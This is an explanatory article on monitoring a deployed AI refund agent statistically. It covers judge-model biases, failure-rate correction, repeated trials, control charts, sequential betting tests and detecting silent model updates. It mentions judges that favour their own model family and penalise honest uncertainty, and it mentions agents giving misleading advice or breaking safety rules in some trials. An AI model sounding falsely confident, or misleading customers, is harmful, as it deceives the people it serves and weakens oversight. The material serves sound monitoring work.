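### Biases that repetition doesn't remove

Some of a judge's errors follow a pattern. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), judges tend to favour answers in a certain position, long or fluent answers, and answers from their own family of models. They also mark down answers that express uncertainty, which human raters did not do. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) adds a bias from the emotional tone of an answer.

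Which of these biases matter depends on what the judge is used for. Position bias arises when a judge compares two answers, so it doesn't affect a monitor that grades one reply at a time. A bias against uncertainty could affect the shop. If the agent honestly tells a customer that it doesn't know when a spare part will arrive, the judge may flag the reply as unhelpful. Its developers might then train the agent to sound confident, which would make misleading advice more likely.

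The evidence on length is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no preference for longer answers among 21 judges, with every bias score below 0.011, though it used a single benchmark and a single rubric. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that judges' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with answer length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. The two results are compatible because a judge may have no preference for long answers and still rely too heavily on length when rating verbosity.

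Running the same judge several times averages out random variation but leaves its biases in place. Adding other judges reduces the bias only where their biases differ. Bias also means that a judge's specificity varies with the type of reply. It may pass 99.5 per cent of acceptable replies that are short and confident, but 97 per cent of those that are hesitant. A change in what customers ask would then change the flag rate even if the agent's advice were as good as before.

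### From flag rate to failure rate

A judge that is unreliable on single replies can still help to estimate how often the agent fails. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Flags come from real failures that the judge catches and from sound replies that it wrongly flags, so:

`flag rate = sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate)`

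Solving for the failure rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

`failure rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)`

In the shop's case, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.00089 / 0.89, which is 0.001. The correction recovers the true rate of one in 1,000. The raw flag rate was almost eleven times that.

It does so exactly because the example supplies the exact sensitivity and specificity. In practice the shop has to estimate both from human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. They treat a correct answer as the positive result, but the formula keeps the same form when a failure is the positive result:

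`variance ≈ [f(1 − f)/n + r² × Se(1 − Se)/a + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/b] / (Se + Sp − 1)²`

Here *f* is the flag rate in *n* replies, *r* is the corrected failure rate, and *Se* and *Sp* are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. People have labelled *a* failures and *b* sound replies to estimate *Se* and *Sp*.

Suppose the shop measured its judge on 100 misleading and 1,000 sound replies and then ran it on 100,000 new ones. The 95 per cent interval around the corrected rate of 0.1 per cent runs from zero to about 0.8 per cent. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity. The judge wrongly flagged 10 of the 1,000 sound replies, but with a different sample it could easily have flagged 5 or 17. Even if the judge graded unlimited new replies, people would have to label nearly 200,000 sound ones to narrow the interval to 0.05 percentage points either side. They could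 get the same precision without a judge by reading about 15,000 randomly chosen replies.

The correction is much more useful for common failures. If one reply in ten were misleading, the same judge and 1,100 labels would give an estimate of 10 per cent, plus or minus 0.9 points. Labelling 1,100 random replies without a judge would give the same estimate, plus or minus 1.8 points.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the raw scores were biased for all six models they studied, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95 per cent intervals contained the true value at least 95 per cent of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they assessed on this benchmark, including Claude Opus 4.6, would have given a more precise estimate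 than the same number of human labels used directly. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone.

The formula can also give a negative failure rate. For the shop, this happens whenever the judge flags fewer than 1 per cent of replies, the share that its false flags alone should produce. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such estimates to zero, which is reasonable arithmetic but doesn't show that failures are absent. In the batch where Zhang and colleagues found 23 defects, the monitor flagged nothing, and no correction can recover a failure rate from a monitor that never responds to failures.

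The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new replies as on the labelled ones. If the specificity of the shop's judge fell from 99.0 to 98.9 per cent, perhaps because its provider had updated it, the corrected failure rate would rise from 0.1 to about 0.2 per cent even if the agent had not changed.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found much larger differences when one judge graded two models. The denominator of the correction, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measures how well a judge separates good outputs from bad. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags both at the same rate. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, the denominator was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. The variance of the estimate grows with the inverse square of the denominator, so an estimate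 based on 0.09 is nearly worthless. Using one set of calibration labels for both models in the biology tests also produced a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

Lee and colleagues stress that the correction still works when the failure rate changes, provided the judge misjudges good and bad outputs at the same rates as before. Fiedler's results show how badly the correction can go wrong when those rates change. A shop can therefore keep its old labels when only the number of failures seems to have changed. After switching its agent to a new model, it should have people label some of the new model's replies before trusting any comparison with the old one.

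### Repeated trials and pass^k

Even a confirmed failure doesn't show whether the agent would make the same mistake again. The shop can find out by giving the agent the same customer request many times in a test environment. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a case succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass^k equals p^k, so an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time passes five attempts in a row only 59 per cent of the time. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which makes it a poor guide for a shop whose customers each get one answer.

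τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recalls that GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed 61 per cent of its retail tasks on one attempt but only 25 per cent on all eight. The gap persists in newer models. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 business tasks, including refunds, with 20 attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5 per cent of single attempts and completed 47.5 per cent of tasks on all 20. Kimi-K3 wasn't far behind on single attempts, at 57.4 per cent, but managed only 17.6 per cent on all 20.

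The failures in these results were also spread unevenly across tasks. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5 per cent chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would succeed on all 20 attempts for only about 0.03 per cent of tasks. It did so for nearly half of them, so its failures were concentrated in the rest. An operator deciding which requests the agent should handle could not see this from an average success rate.

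Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain how to estimate pass^k from a limited number of attempts. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. With 18 successes in 20 attempts and k = 5, every attempt succeeded in 8,568 of 15,504 groups, or 55 per cent. Raising the observed success rate of 0.9 to the fifth power gives 59 per cent, but this shortcut overstates reliability on average.

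Repeating the same tasks does not replace testing more tasks. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu found that treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks made the margin of error almost three times too small. Further attempts would show more precisely how the agent does on those 20 tasks, but not how it does on the requests that the shop left out.

A perfect score on a few attempts is also weak evidence. Song recommends three to five trials per case before a release and, for safety rules, requires every trial to pass. That is a sensible minimum, but an agent that breaks a safety rule in one attempt out of ten would still pass all five trials 59 per cent of the time. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, five passes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55 per cent.

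If a model judge grades the attempts, its errors affect the result too. If the judge wrongly fails 1 per cent of good attempts and its errors are independent, a flawless agent would pass 20 attempts in a row only 82 per cent of the time. If the judge consistently misreads a certain kind of case, it may pass every bad attempt or fail every good one, and the result will look like solid evidence about the agent. A person should therefore read at least one of the transcripts before anyone draws conclusions from the repeats.

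### Acting on a flag, acting on a rate

A single flag is a good reason to read the transcript. If someone at the shop reads the 1,089 flagged replies, they will find about 90 misleading ones, while the same number of random replies would contain about one. A flag can also justify an easy step that does little harm if the judge is wrong, such as having the agent rewrite the reply before it goes out. Whether an 8 per cent chance of a fault justifies holding a reply for a person to review depends on how much harm the delay or a misleading reply could do. One flag alone can't justify rewriting the agent's prompt or retraining the model, since about eleven in twelve flags are false.

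Once a person confirms the failure, the shop knows that one customer received bad advice and can put that right. If repeated trials then show that the agent usually gives the same advice in that situation, the shop has a much better reason to change the prompt.

A corrected failure rate can support a decision about the agent as a whole, such as whether to keep a new version, if its interval is narrow enough and the labels come from the replies in question. With an estimate of 0.1 per cent and an interval up to 0.8 per cent, the shop can't tell whether this month was worse than last month. Even a precise rate doesn't identify the affected customers. If the shop wants to contact the 100 people in 100,000 who received misleading advice, it can find about 90 of them by reading the flagged replies, about a thousand of which will be sound.

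## Control charts and change detection: telling a trend from chance

The number of replies that the shop's judge flags will vary from day to day even if the agent, the judge and the customers stay the same. Investigating every rise means spending most of that work on chance variation, but if nobody investigates any, a real decline can continue for months. The standard methods for detecting drift come from factories, which had this problem long before software did.

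### Common causes and special causes

The control chart came out of the Bell telephone company in 1924. Shewhart (1931) set out the idea behind it in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*. He called a process controlled if past experience lets someone predict, at least within limits, how it will vary. Anyone who writes the letter "a" twenty times will produce twenty slightly different letters, but they stay within a range typical of the writer. Statisticians now attribute this ordinary variation to common causes, the many small influences that are always present. A special cause, which Shewhart called "assignable", is something that has changed, such as a new supplier in a factory or an edited prompt in a deployed AI model.

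The size of a rise isn't enough to tell a trend from chance. Shewhart gives a year of monthly inspection figures for two kinds of apparatus, each with about 1 per cent defective on average. In May, 15 of 498 pieces of the first kind were defective, and in February, 3 of 99 pieces of the second kind were, which is 3.0 per cent in both cases. But a limit three standard deviations above the average is about 2.5 per cent for the first kind and, because the samples were smaller, about 3.3 per cent for the second, so only the first figure was a reason to look for a cause.

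Shewhart insisted that theory alone could not justify such limits and that they had to be shown to work in practice. He cited about thirty mass-produced telephone parts, for which engineers looked for a cause whenever a monthly figure fell outside its limits. Between 1923–24 and 1926, the share of results counted as controlled rose from 68 to 84 per cent, and the average share of defective parts fell from 1.4 to 0.8 per cent. In tests of a new insulating material, several averages fell outside the limits, and the researchers found and removed several causes. The next series stayed inside the limits, and the researchers found no more causes despite considerable further work.

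The two kinds of cause need different remedies. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, argued that a worker can usually identify and correct a special cause, while common causes belong to the system, which only management can change. His list of common causes includes hasty design, poor training and unreliable tests. From experience he attributed about 85 per cent of trouble to the system, though he offered the figure only as an indication. Removing a special cause returns the process to its usual level without improving the system.

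If someone deleted a line from the refund agent's prompt last Tuesday, the shop can put the line back. But if the agent has misled one customer in 1,000 since its launch, no single day's log will contain the explanation, and the shop would need a different model, better tools or new instructions.

Shewhart's *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control* (1939) also separates two kinds of limit that people easily confuse. Tolerance limits define whether a finished piece is acceptable, while action limits, which are usually narrower, are used to judge when to examine the process that made it. A piece outside the action limits but within tolerance is still acceptable. The shop's $100 refund limit is a tolerance limit on each individual payment. A control chart has no bearing on whether a given payment was allowed, and a process can stay within its action limits for years while producing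 a small, steady number of forbidden payments.

### Deming's funnel

Deming used an experiment to show what happens when people treat common causes as special ones. Someone drops marbles through a funnel aimed at a target on a sheet of paper. The marbles roll a little, so most miss. The obvious response is to move the funnel after each drop to make up for the last miss. If a marble lands three centimetres left of the target, the funnel moves three centimetres right.

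Let *f* be the funnel's position and *e* the random roll of the marble, both measured from the target along one line. The marble lands at *f* + *e*. Moving the funnel by that distance in the opposite direction puts it at *f* − (*f* + *e*), which is −*e*. The next marble therefore lands at:

`next result = new roll − last roll`

The two rolls are independent, so their variances add, and the results have twice the variance they would have had with the funnel left alone. Reshef's *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* gives an example with 15 drops, in which the squared misses add up to 114 with a fixed funnel and 310 with a corrected one. That is more than double, but with only 15 drops, chance could explain the excess.

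Another of Deming's rules is to place the funnel over the spot where the last marble landed. The results then wander away from the target, and the variance grows with every drop. An operator does something similar by replacing the baseline each week with last week's figures. Each week looks normal compared with the one before, so a slow drift never appears on the chart.

The Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* describes an experiment with a catapult. The results varied most when volunteers adjusted their aim as they thought necessary, and much less after the team fixed the catapult in place and made everyone hold and launch it the same way.

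### Patching a prompt after every failure

The funnel applies almost exactly to one case in the shop. Suppose the true share of refund requests granted is steady at 60 per cent, and the weekly figure varies by 2.6 percentage points through chance. If a manager tells the agent each Monday to be slightly stricter or more generous, by just enough to cancel last week's deviation, the weekly variation would rise to about 3.7 points, with no benefit.

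The funnel is only an analogy for patching a prompt after a single failure, because adding a sentence does not shift the agent's behavior by an equal and opposite amount. There are still good reasons to expect some of the same harm. When failures are as rare as in the earlier example, most of the judge's flags are false, so most patches would correct the agent for the judge's mistakes. Patches can also change replies that were fine. For example, the agent that Xiao and colleagues tested completed far fewer permitted tasks once its prompt contained the full procedure.

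A useless patch can also easily seem to have worked, because an agent that fails only occasionally will often pass a short run of trials anyway.

Deming's result from the funnel experiment depends on the aim already being right and each error being independent of the last. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, accepted the result but argued that these conditions are uncommon in continuous-process industries, where automatic adjustment had worked very well for decades. If the target or the process really moves, a fixed funnel will miss by the same distance every time.

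Smaller corrections also do much less harm. Correcting a fraction *g* of each deviation multiplies the variance of a stable process by 2/(2 − *g*). A full correction therefore doubles the variance, while a correction of one fifth raises it by 11 per cent and would still remove about nine tenths of a lasting shift within ten corrections.

Many of an agent's failures are systematic, unlike the roll of a marble. In the tests by Li and colleagues, failures were concentrated in certain tasks. If the agent gives bad advice about spare parts in 19 of 20 trials, leaving the prompt alone would be a mistake, even if the overall failure rate is stable. Deming would call this a fault of the system, and he recommended changing the system. Patching does harm when it is done without checking whether the failure repeats and without rerunning the cases that used to pass.

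### Three charts

A Shewhart chart compares each new figure with fixed limits. For a share measured on *n* replies a day, with baseline *p₀*, the chart signals if the day's share *x* satisfies either condition:

`x > p₀ + 3σ or x < p₀ − 3σ, where σ = √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)`

This chart uses only the latest figure, so five days in a row just below the upper limit would not set it off, although such a run would be very unlikely by chance. Two other charts add up evidence from earlier days.

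The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, mixes each new figure with the previous average:

`z(t) = λ × x(t) + (1 − λ) × z(t − 1)`

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, today's figure gets 20 per cent of the weight, yesterday's gets 16 per cent and the previous day's gets 12.8 per cent. An average varies less than a single day's figure, so its limits are closer together. Once the chart has run for a while, they are at `p₀ ± L × σ × √(λ/(2 − λ))`, where *L* is often about 3.

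The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, was the invention of the statistician E. S. Page in 1954. To detect an increase, it keeps a running total of how far the figures exceed the baseline:

`U(t) = max(0, U(t − 1) + x(t) − p₀ − K)`

The chart subtracts an allowance, *K*, each day so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. The total can't fall below zero, so an agent's run of good days can't hide a later decline. The chart signals when *U* exceeds a threshold *H*. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best allowance is half the shift the operator wants to catch. No other CUSUM with the same false alarm rate detects a shift of that size sooner, on average.

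Machine-learning engineers often use the same method under the name "Page-Hinkley test". Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, show that the two are mathematically equivalent but point out that the two fields set the baseline differently. Quality engineers take it from a target or from earlier data, while machine-learning versions mostly use the average of all observations so far, including the current one. After a change, that average moves towards the new behaviour and hides part of the shift. Franck and colleagues also found little or no discussion in the machine-learning literature on the test of how much the process normally varies, which an operator has to know to choose *K* and *H* sensibly.

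### A rise from 2 to 2.5 per cent

Suppose the shop makes its judge stricter, and the judge now flags 2 per cent of replies in an ordinary month. It reads 1,000 replies a day, so it flags 20 a day on average. Then the true flag rate rises to 2.5 per cent, or 25 replies a day, and stays there.

At the baseline rate, σ is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or 0.44 percentage points, which is about 4.4 flags. The rise of 5 flags is 1.13σ. The upper limit of the Shewhart chart is 20 + 3 × 4.43, or 33.3 flags, so the chart signals on any day with 34 or more. At the new rate, the binomial distribution gives about a 4.8 per cent chance of a signal on a given day, so the average wait is 1/0.048, or 21 days. Treating the counts as normally distributed with their old spread gives 33 days, which is too long, mainly because the daily count varies more at the higher rate.

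For the CUSUM, let the allowance be 0.5σ, or 2.2 flags, and the threshold 5σ, or 22.1 flags. Each day the chart adds the number of flags minus 22.2. One possible week after the rise would look like this:

| Day | Replies flagged | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 19 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 26 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 29 | 15.4 |
| 6 | 23 | 16.2 |
| 7 | 30 | 24.0 (alarm) |

None of these days comes close to 34 flags. After the rise, the total grows by an average of 2.8 flags a day, so it would take about 8 days to reach the threshold. A standard formula that also allows for chance variation and for the floor at zero gives 8.5 days. This is consistent with the average of 10.4 observations that SigmaXL, a maker of statistical software, publishes for a slightly smaller shift of 1σ with the same settings.

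An EWMA with λ = 0.2 and *L* = 3 has an upper limit of 2.44 per cent. If there were exactly 25 flags every day, the average would pass that limit on the tenth day.

The shop could also keep the Shewhart chart and plot weekly figures. With 7,000 replies a week, the upper limit falls to 2.50 per cent, so each week after the rise has about an even chance of producing a signal. The average wait would be two weeks, still longer than with the CUSUM.

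The CUSUM's advantage disappears when the change is large. If the flag rate jumped to 4 per cent, the Shewhart chart would signal on the first day about 85 per cent of the time, while the CUSUM would usually need two days. An operator who worries about both sudden breakdowns and slow decline can run both charts, though this will produce some extra false alarms.

The choice of chart matters less for the refund trend. If the share of refunds granted had risen by exactly 1.5 points each week, a CUSUM with the same settings would have signalled in the fifth week and a Shewhart chart in the sixth.

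### Average run length

The average run length is the expected number of observations until a chart signals. Operators want it to be long when nothing has changed, because every signal is then a false alarm, and short after a change, because it then measures the detection delay. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives the standard figure of one false alarm every 370 observations, on average, for a Shewhart chart with limits on both sides and normally distributed data.

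A chart's settings trade one run length against the other. This table gives both for the shop's judge, using charts that detect only increases. The CUSUMs all have an allowance of 0.5σ, and their run lengths are approximate.

| Chart | Days to detect a rise to 2.5% | Days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, limit at 2σ | 4 | 30 |
| Shewhart, limit at 3σ | 21 | 410 |
| CUSUM, threshold 3σ | 5 | 95 |
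| CUSUM, threshold 4σ | 7 | 250 |
| CUSUM, threshold 5σ | 8.5 | 650 |
| CUSUM, threshold 6σ | 10 | 1,700 |

For this rise, the CUSUM with a 5σ threshold is better than the three-sigma chart in both columns. Among the CUSUMs, each extra σ on the threshold adds only about a day and a half of delay but makes false alarms more than two and a half times rarer. The right setting depends on how much work or disruption an alarm causes. An alarm that only makes someone read fifty transcripts could reasonably go off by mistake once a quarter. If the alarm shuts down refunds, the shop would want a threshold of 6σ or higher.

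Individual run lengths also vary widely around the average. The three-sigma chart detects the rise in 21 days on average, but about one time in eight it takes more than six weeks. Each additional chart also adds false alarms. If the shop ran the 5σ CUSUM separately on 20 kinds of request, it should expect a false alarm from one of them roughly every month.

### When the baseline is wrong

All of these figures assume that the baseline is exactly 2 per cent and that the replies are independent, but neither assumption is likely to be quite true.

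The shop has to estimate its baseline from past data. With 25 days of 1,000 replies each, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.09 percentage points. If the true rate were 2.09 per cent and the shop used 2.00, even this small error would make the 5σ CUSUM give a false alarm about every 160 days instead of every 650, because the chart would be adding up a deviation that had been there from the start. In Shewhart's experience, nobody could safely conclude that a process was in control until at least 25 consecutive samples of four had stayed within their limits, and some purposes required 1,000 observations or more.

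Replies that share a cause also make the daily count vary more than the formula predicts. A courier strike, for example, might lead hundreds of customers to ask the same awkward question on one day. If the real standard deviation were 30 per cent larger than the formula gives, the three-sigma limit would really be a 2.3-sigma limit, and false alarms would come every few months instead of every 410 days. The shop can reduce this problem by measuring the variation directly from its baseline period and comparing Mondays with Mondays. Shewhart recommended grouping data in this way, by conditions that might matter.

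The flag rate also depends on the judge. If the judge's specificity fell by half a percentage point, the flag rate would rise from 2 to about 2.5 per cent, and the chart would signal just as fast as if the agent had caused the rise. Deming argued that measurement is itself a process and needs its own control chart. The shop could keep a fixed set of human-labelled replies, have the judge grade them every week and chart the results separately.

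### Repeated looks at a significance test

Another common way to test for a change is to compare this month's flag rate with the baseline and calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. With the usual cut-off of 5 per cent, the test gives a false positive one time in twenty when nothing has changed.

That guarantee holds for a single test at a time fixed in advance, but a monitoring team tests again every day and acts the first time the result is significant. If the shop tested each day's figures separately, the chance of at least one false positive in 30 days would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 per cent. If it tested all the data collected so far, the chance would be lower, because each day's result overlaps with the previous one, but it would still grow with each test. It is about 14 per cent after five equally spaced tests, 19 per cent after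 ten and 25 per cent after twenty. If the testing continues indefinitely, a false positive is certain eventually.

Statisticians call this problem optional stopping, because the analyst decides when to stop based on the data. Xie thinks it is a particular concern for language models, since people prompt them repeatedly and may use only some of the outputs. With a control chart, the analyst accepts that there will be false alarms and sets how often they occur. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) call for explicit error rates of this kind in methods for monitoring medical AI. Another solution is a test that remains valid however often the analyst checks the results.

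### Betting against "no change"

Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, reply by reply, that the flag rate has risen. If the rate is still 2 per cent, the bets are fair and the gambler can't expect to make money. A large profit is therefore evidence that the rate has risen.

For the shop's judge, a suitable bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.25 (0.025/0.020) when the judge flags a reply and by about 0.995 (0.975/0.980) when it doesn't. At a flag rate of 2 per cent, the average multiplier is exactly 1 (0.02 × 1.25 + 0.98 × 0.975/0.980). A day with 25 flags in 1,000 replies raises the money by 81 per cent, and a day with 20 flags cuts it by 42 per cent.

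Under Ville's inequality, the chance that $1 ever grows to $20 through fair bets is at most 1 in 20. Because the limit covers every point in the betting, the shop can do what an ordinary test doesn't allow: look every day, or after every reply, and stop whenever it likes, while the chance of a false alarm remains at most 5 per cent in total.

A single bet is badly suited to long monitoring, however. After a month of ordinary days, the gambler would have less than a millionth of a dollar left and would need weeks to recover once the rate did rise. The solution is to stake a new dollar every day and add up the value of all the stakes:

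`M(t) = (1 + M(t − 1)) × growth on day t`

If nothing has changed, the expected total is at most the number of dollars staked. So if the alarm goes off only when the total reaches $650, the average time to a false alarm is at least 650 days. This is a guaranteed minimum, whereas the CUSUM figures in the table are approximations. The guarantee slows detection very little. If the shop normally gets 20 flags a day and the count then rises to exactly 25 a day, the total passes $650 on the ninth day.

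The guarantee still depends on the baseline. If the true rate was 2.09 per cent from the start, the bets favour the gambler and the alarm will go off too often.

### Learning what to bet on

The shop's gambler knew what to look for because the judge had already reduced each reply to "flagged" or "not flagged". If the agent's replies change in a way the judge's rubric doesn't cover, the flag rate may not change. It is possible to monitor everything at once, but this weakens the test because the change has to stand out against variation in hundreds of irrelevant features.

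In experiments published in October 2026, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues tested a program that learns what to bet on (*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*). Before each new text or image arrives, the program uses the earlier ones to estimate when a change may have happened and trains a small classifier to tell "before" from "after". It then bets that the classifier will give the next item a high "after" score. Because the program fixes each bet before seeing the item, it can change how it bets as often as needed without making the bets unfair.

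The program needs the average score of items from before the change to determine which scores are high. It estimates this average from a calibration set, a sample that it keeps out of training. The guarantee on false alarms is therefore approximate and becomes exact as the calibration set grows. In simulations, 30 items were enough, but with ten, false alarms came too early when the target was one per 10,000 observations.

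Zhou and colleagues compared several of these learning monitors with fixed ones, which score every item by a preset method. One learning monitor worked on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text or image. Another had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, propose yes-or-no questions about what might have changed. An ensemble averaged the two.

In a stream of restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned the restaurant's ambience rose from 52 to 88 per cent. The monitor with yes-or-no questions detected the change faster than all but a monitor given the true direction of the change, and was only slightly slower than that one. Its questions included whether the review mentioned the atmosphere. A fixed monitor aimed at reviews about ambience was surprisingly slow, apparently because a written description of the change poorly matched how the embeddings represented it. In photographs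 of seabirds, the share of birds with yellow bills rose from 17 to 64 per cent and, in a separate test, the share with white crowns rose from 30 to 95 per cent. The ensemble was fastest in both tests.

The third test used real clinical notes from the rheumatology department of the University of California, San Francisco, which an AI scribe had drafted and doctors had corrected. In February 2026 the scribe's vendor updated the model without detailing the changes. Zhou and colleagues drew streams of notes from the 60 days before and the 60 days after the update. All the learning monitors detected the change substantially faster than the fixed ones. This time the embeddings did better than the yes-or-no questions, probably because the update had altered the whole structure of the drafts. The questions were more useful to the hospital's AI team because they showed what was different, such as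 a drop in edits that removed unneeded content. A typical run with questions cost about $14 on the clinical notes and $2 to $3 on the other data.

These results are good evidence that a monitor can learn what to look for and still limit false alarms, but weaker evidence of how quickly it would detect changes in ordinary use. The artificial changes were far larger than a rise from 2 to 2.5 per cent, and the clinical test covered a single update in one department. The streams were also random draws, which removes the weekly cycles and clusters of similar cases that a real service would have. The guarantee also fails if the language model that answers the questions changes during monitoring, for the same reason that it fails when a judge changes.

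Even a correct alarm doesn't show whether the change is bad. Many of the rheumatologists said that the update had improved the structure of the notes, cut unnecessary information and made medication details more precise. If the alarm had triggered an automatic rollback, the hospital would have withdrawn a version that its doctors preferred.

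## Drift in language models: what moved, and whether it matters

A control chart can correctly signal a change in the flag rate without showing what caused it or whether it does harm. The rate depends on what customers ask, how the agent replies and how the judge evaluates those replies, so a change in any of them can raise it. The shop needs to know both the cause and the harm, if any, before it rewrites a prompt or rolls back a model.

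### Four sources of an apparent change

Suppose the judge flags more replies in May than in March. The customers' requests may have changed, perhaps because a bad batch of kettles has led more people to ask about refund deadlines, which the agent handles badly. The model or its harness may have changed, through an update by the provider or an edit to the prompt. The judge may have become stricter. Or the facts may have changed. If the shop shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14, an agent that still tells customers 30 is now misleading them, even though its behavior hasn't changed.

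To tell these apart, the shop can rerun a fixed set of prompts through the agent, have the judge regrade a fixed set of replies that people have labelled, and recalculate the live figures as if the mix of requests had stayed the same. If only one thing has changed, the results should look like this, apart from chance variation:

| What changed | Fixed prompts, rerun | Labelled replies, regraded | Live rate, reweighted by request type |
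|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' requests | Same replies | Same verdicts | Returns to the baseline |
| Model or harness | Different replies | Same verdicts | Stays shifted |
| Judge | Same replies | Different verdicts | Stays shifted |
| Facts of the world | Same replies, some now wrong | Same verdicts, some now wrong | Shifts only if the judge knows the new facts |

Several sources can also change together. If one company's model runs both the agent and the judge, a single update may alter both.

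### When customers ask for different things

The share of refund requests that the agent grants rose from 60 per cent in March to 72 per cent in May. It could have happened like this:

| Type of request | Share of requests, March | Granted, March | Share of requests, May | Granted, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty goods | 40% | 90% | 64% | 90% |
| Change of mind | 60% | 40% | 36% | 40% |
| All requests | 100% | 60% | 100% | 72% |

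Here the agent treats each type of request as it did in March, but more customers have faulty goods. To test for this, the shop combines May's rates with March's mix:

`reweighted share = 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.60`

Reweighting removes the rise, so the change in the mix of requests explains all of it. If the mix had stayed the same and the agent had begun to grant 60 per cent of change-of-mind requests, the overall share would also have reached 72 per cent, but reweighting would not have lowered it. With 350 requests a week, the reweighted share varies by about 2.7 points through chance, hardly more than the raw share does.

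Reweighting only corrects for differences that the shop records. If "faulty goods" meant scratched lamps in March and dangerous kettles in May, the agent may be right to grant more of those requests, but the calculation would wrongly suggest that the agent had changed. A type of request that didn't exist in March has no March share to use. And if a model sorts the requests into types, a change in that model can look like a change in the customers.

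### When the model or harness changes

Rerunning fixed prompts rules out changes in customers' messages as the cause of drift. The shop could send the same 200 customer messages through its agent every night, using recorded tool results so that a real order's progress doesn't alter the replies. It could also send some prompts straight to the model. If the model's replies stay the same while the agent's change, the cause is probably in the harness. Recorded results would hide a change in the tools, such as a new date format, so the shop has to check the live tools separately.

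Providers may alter a hosted model without telling customers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some services report the logarithms of the highest ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used these numbers to look for unannounced changes at 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities for the first token of the reply. They then compared each run of 24 readings with the 24 before it, and counted a change only if the difference was far larger than that endpoint's usual variation.

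Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable, and none occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The changes remain suspected because no provider confirmed one. When the researchers asked about earlier cases, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

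The method costs about 14 cents per endpoint per year at GPT-4.1's prices, and in laboratory tests it could detect a single step of further training. It can't distinguish a change of model from a change of hardware or software. In one case the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider had made a superficial change to how the system splits text into tokens.

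Only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported the probabilities that this method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up, presents a method that uses only the replies. It searches for prompts where two candidates for the first token are almost equally likely, so that even a slight change in the model can change which is more likely. In a test on 131 endpoints, such prompts were easy to find for most models. In laboratory tests, the method was about as accurate as the earlier one and cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only replies.

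An alarm from either method is a good reason to run the shop's own prompts that day. It is weak evidence that customers are affected, since a change that shows up in the reply to "x" may make no difference to advice about refunds.

The shop also has to know how much its results vary when nothing has changed. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 coding prompts on seven Claude models, three to five times each. A database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed one the next. They took this as a sign that the provider had silently changed its systems. With so few runs, ordinary variation is at least as good an explanation, and they list randomness among the causes that a customer can't rule out.

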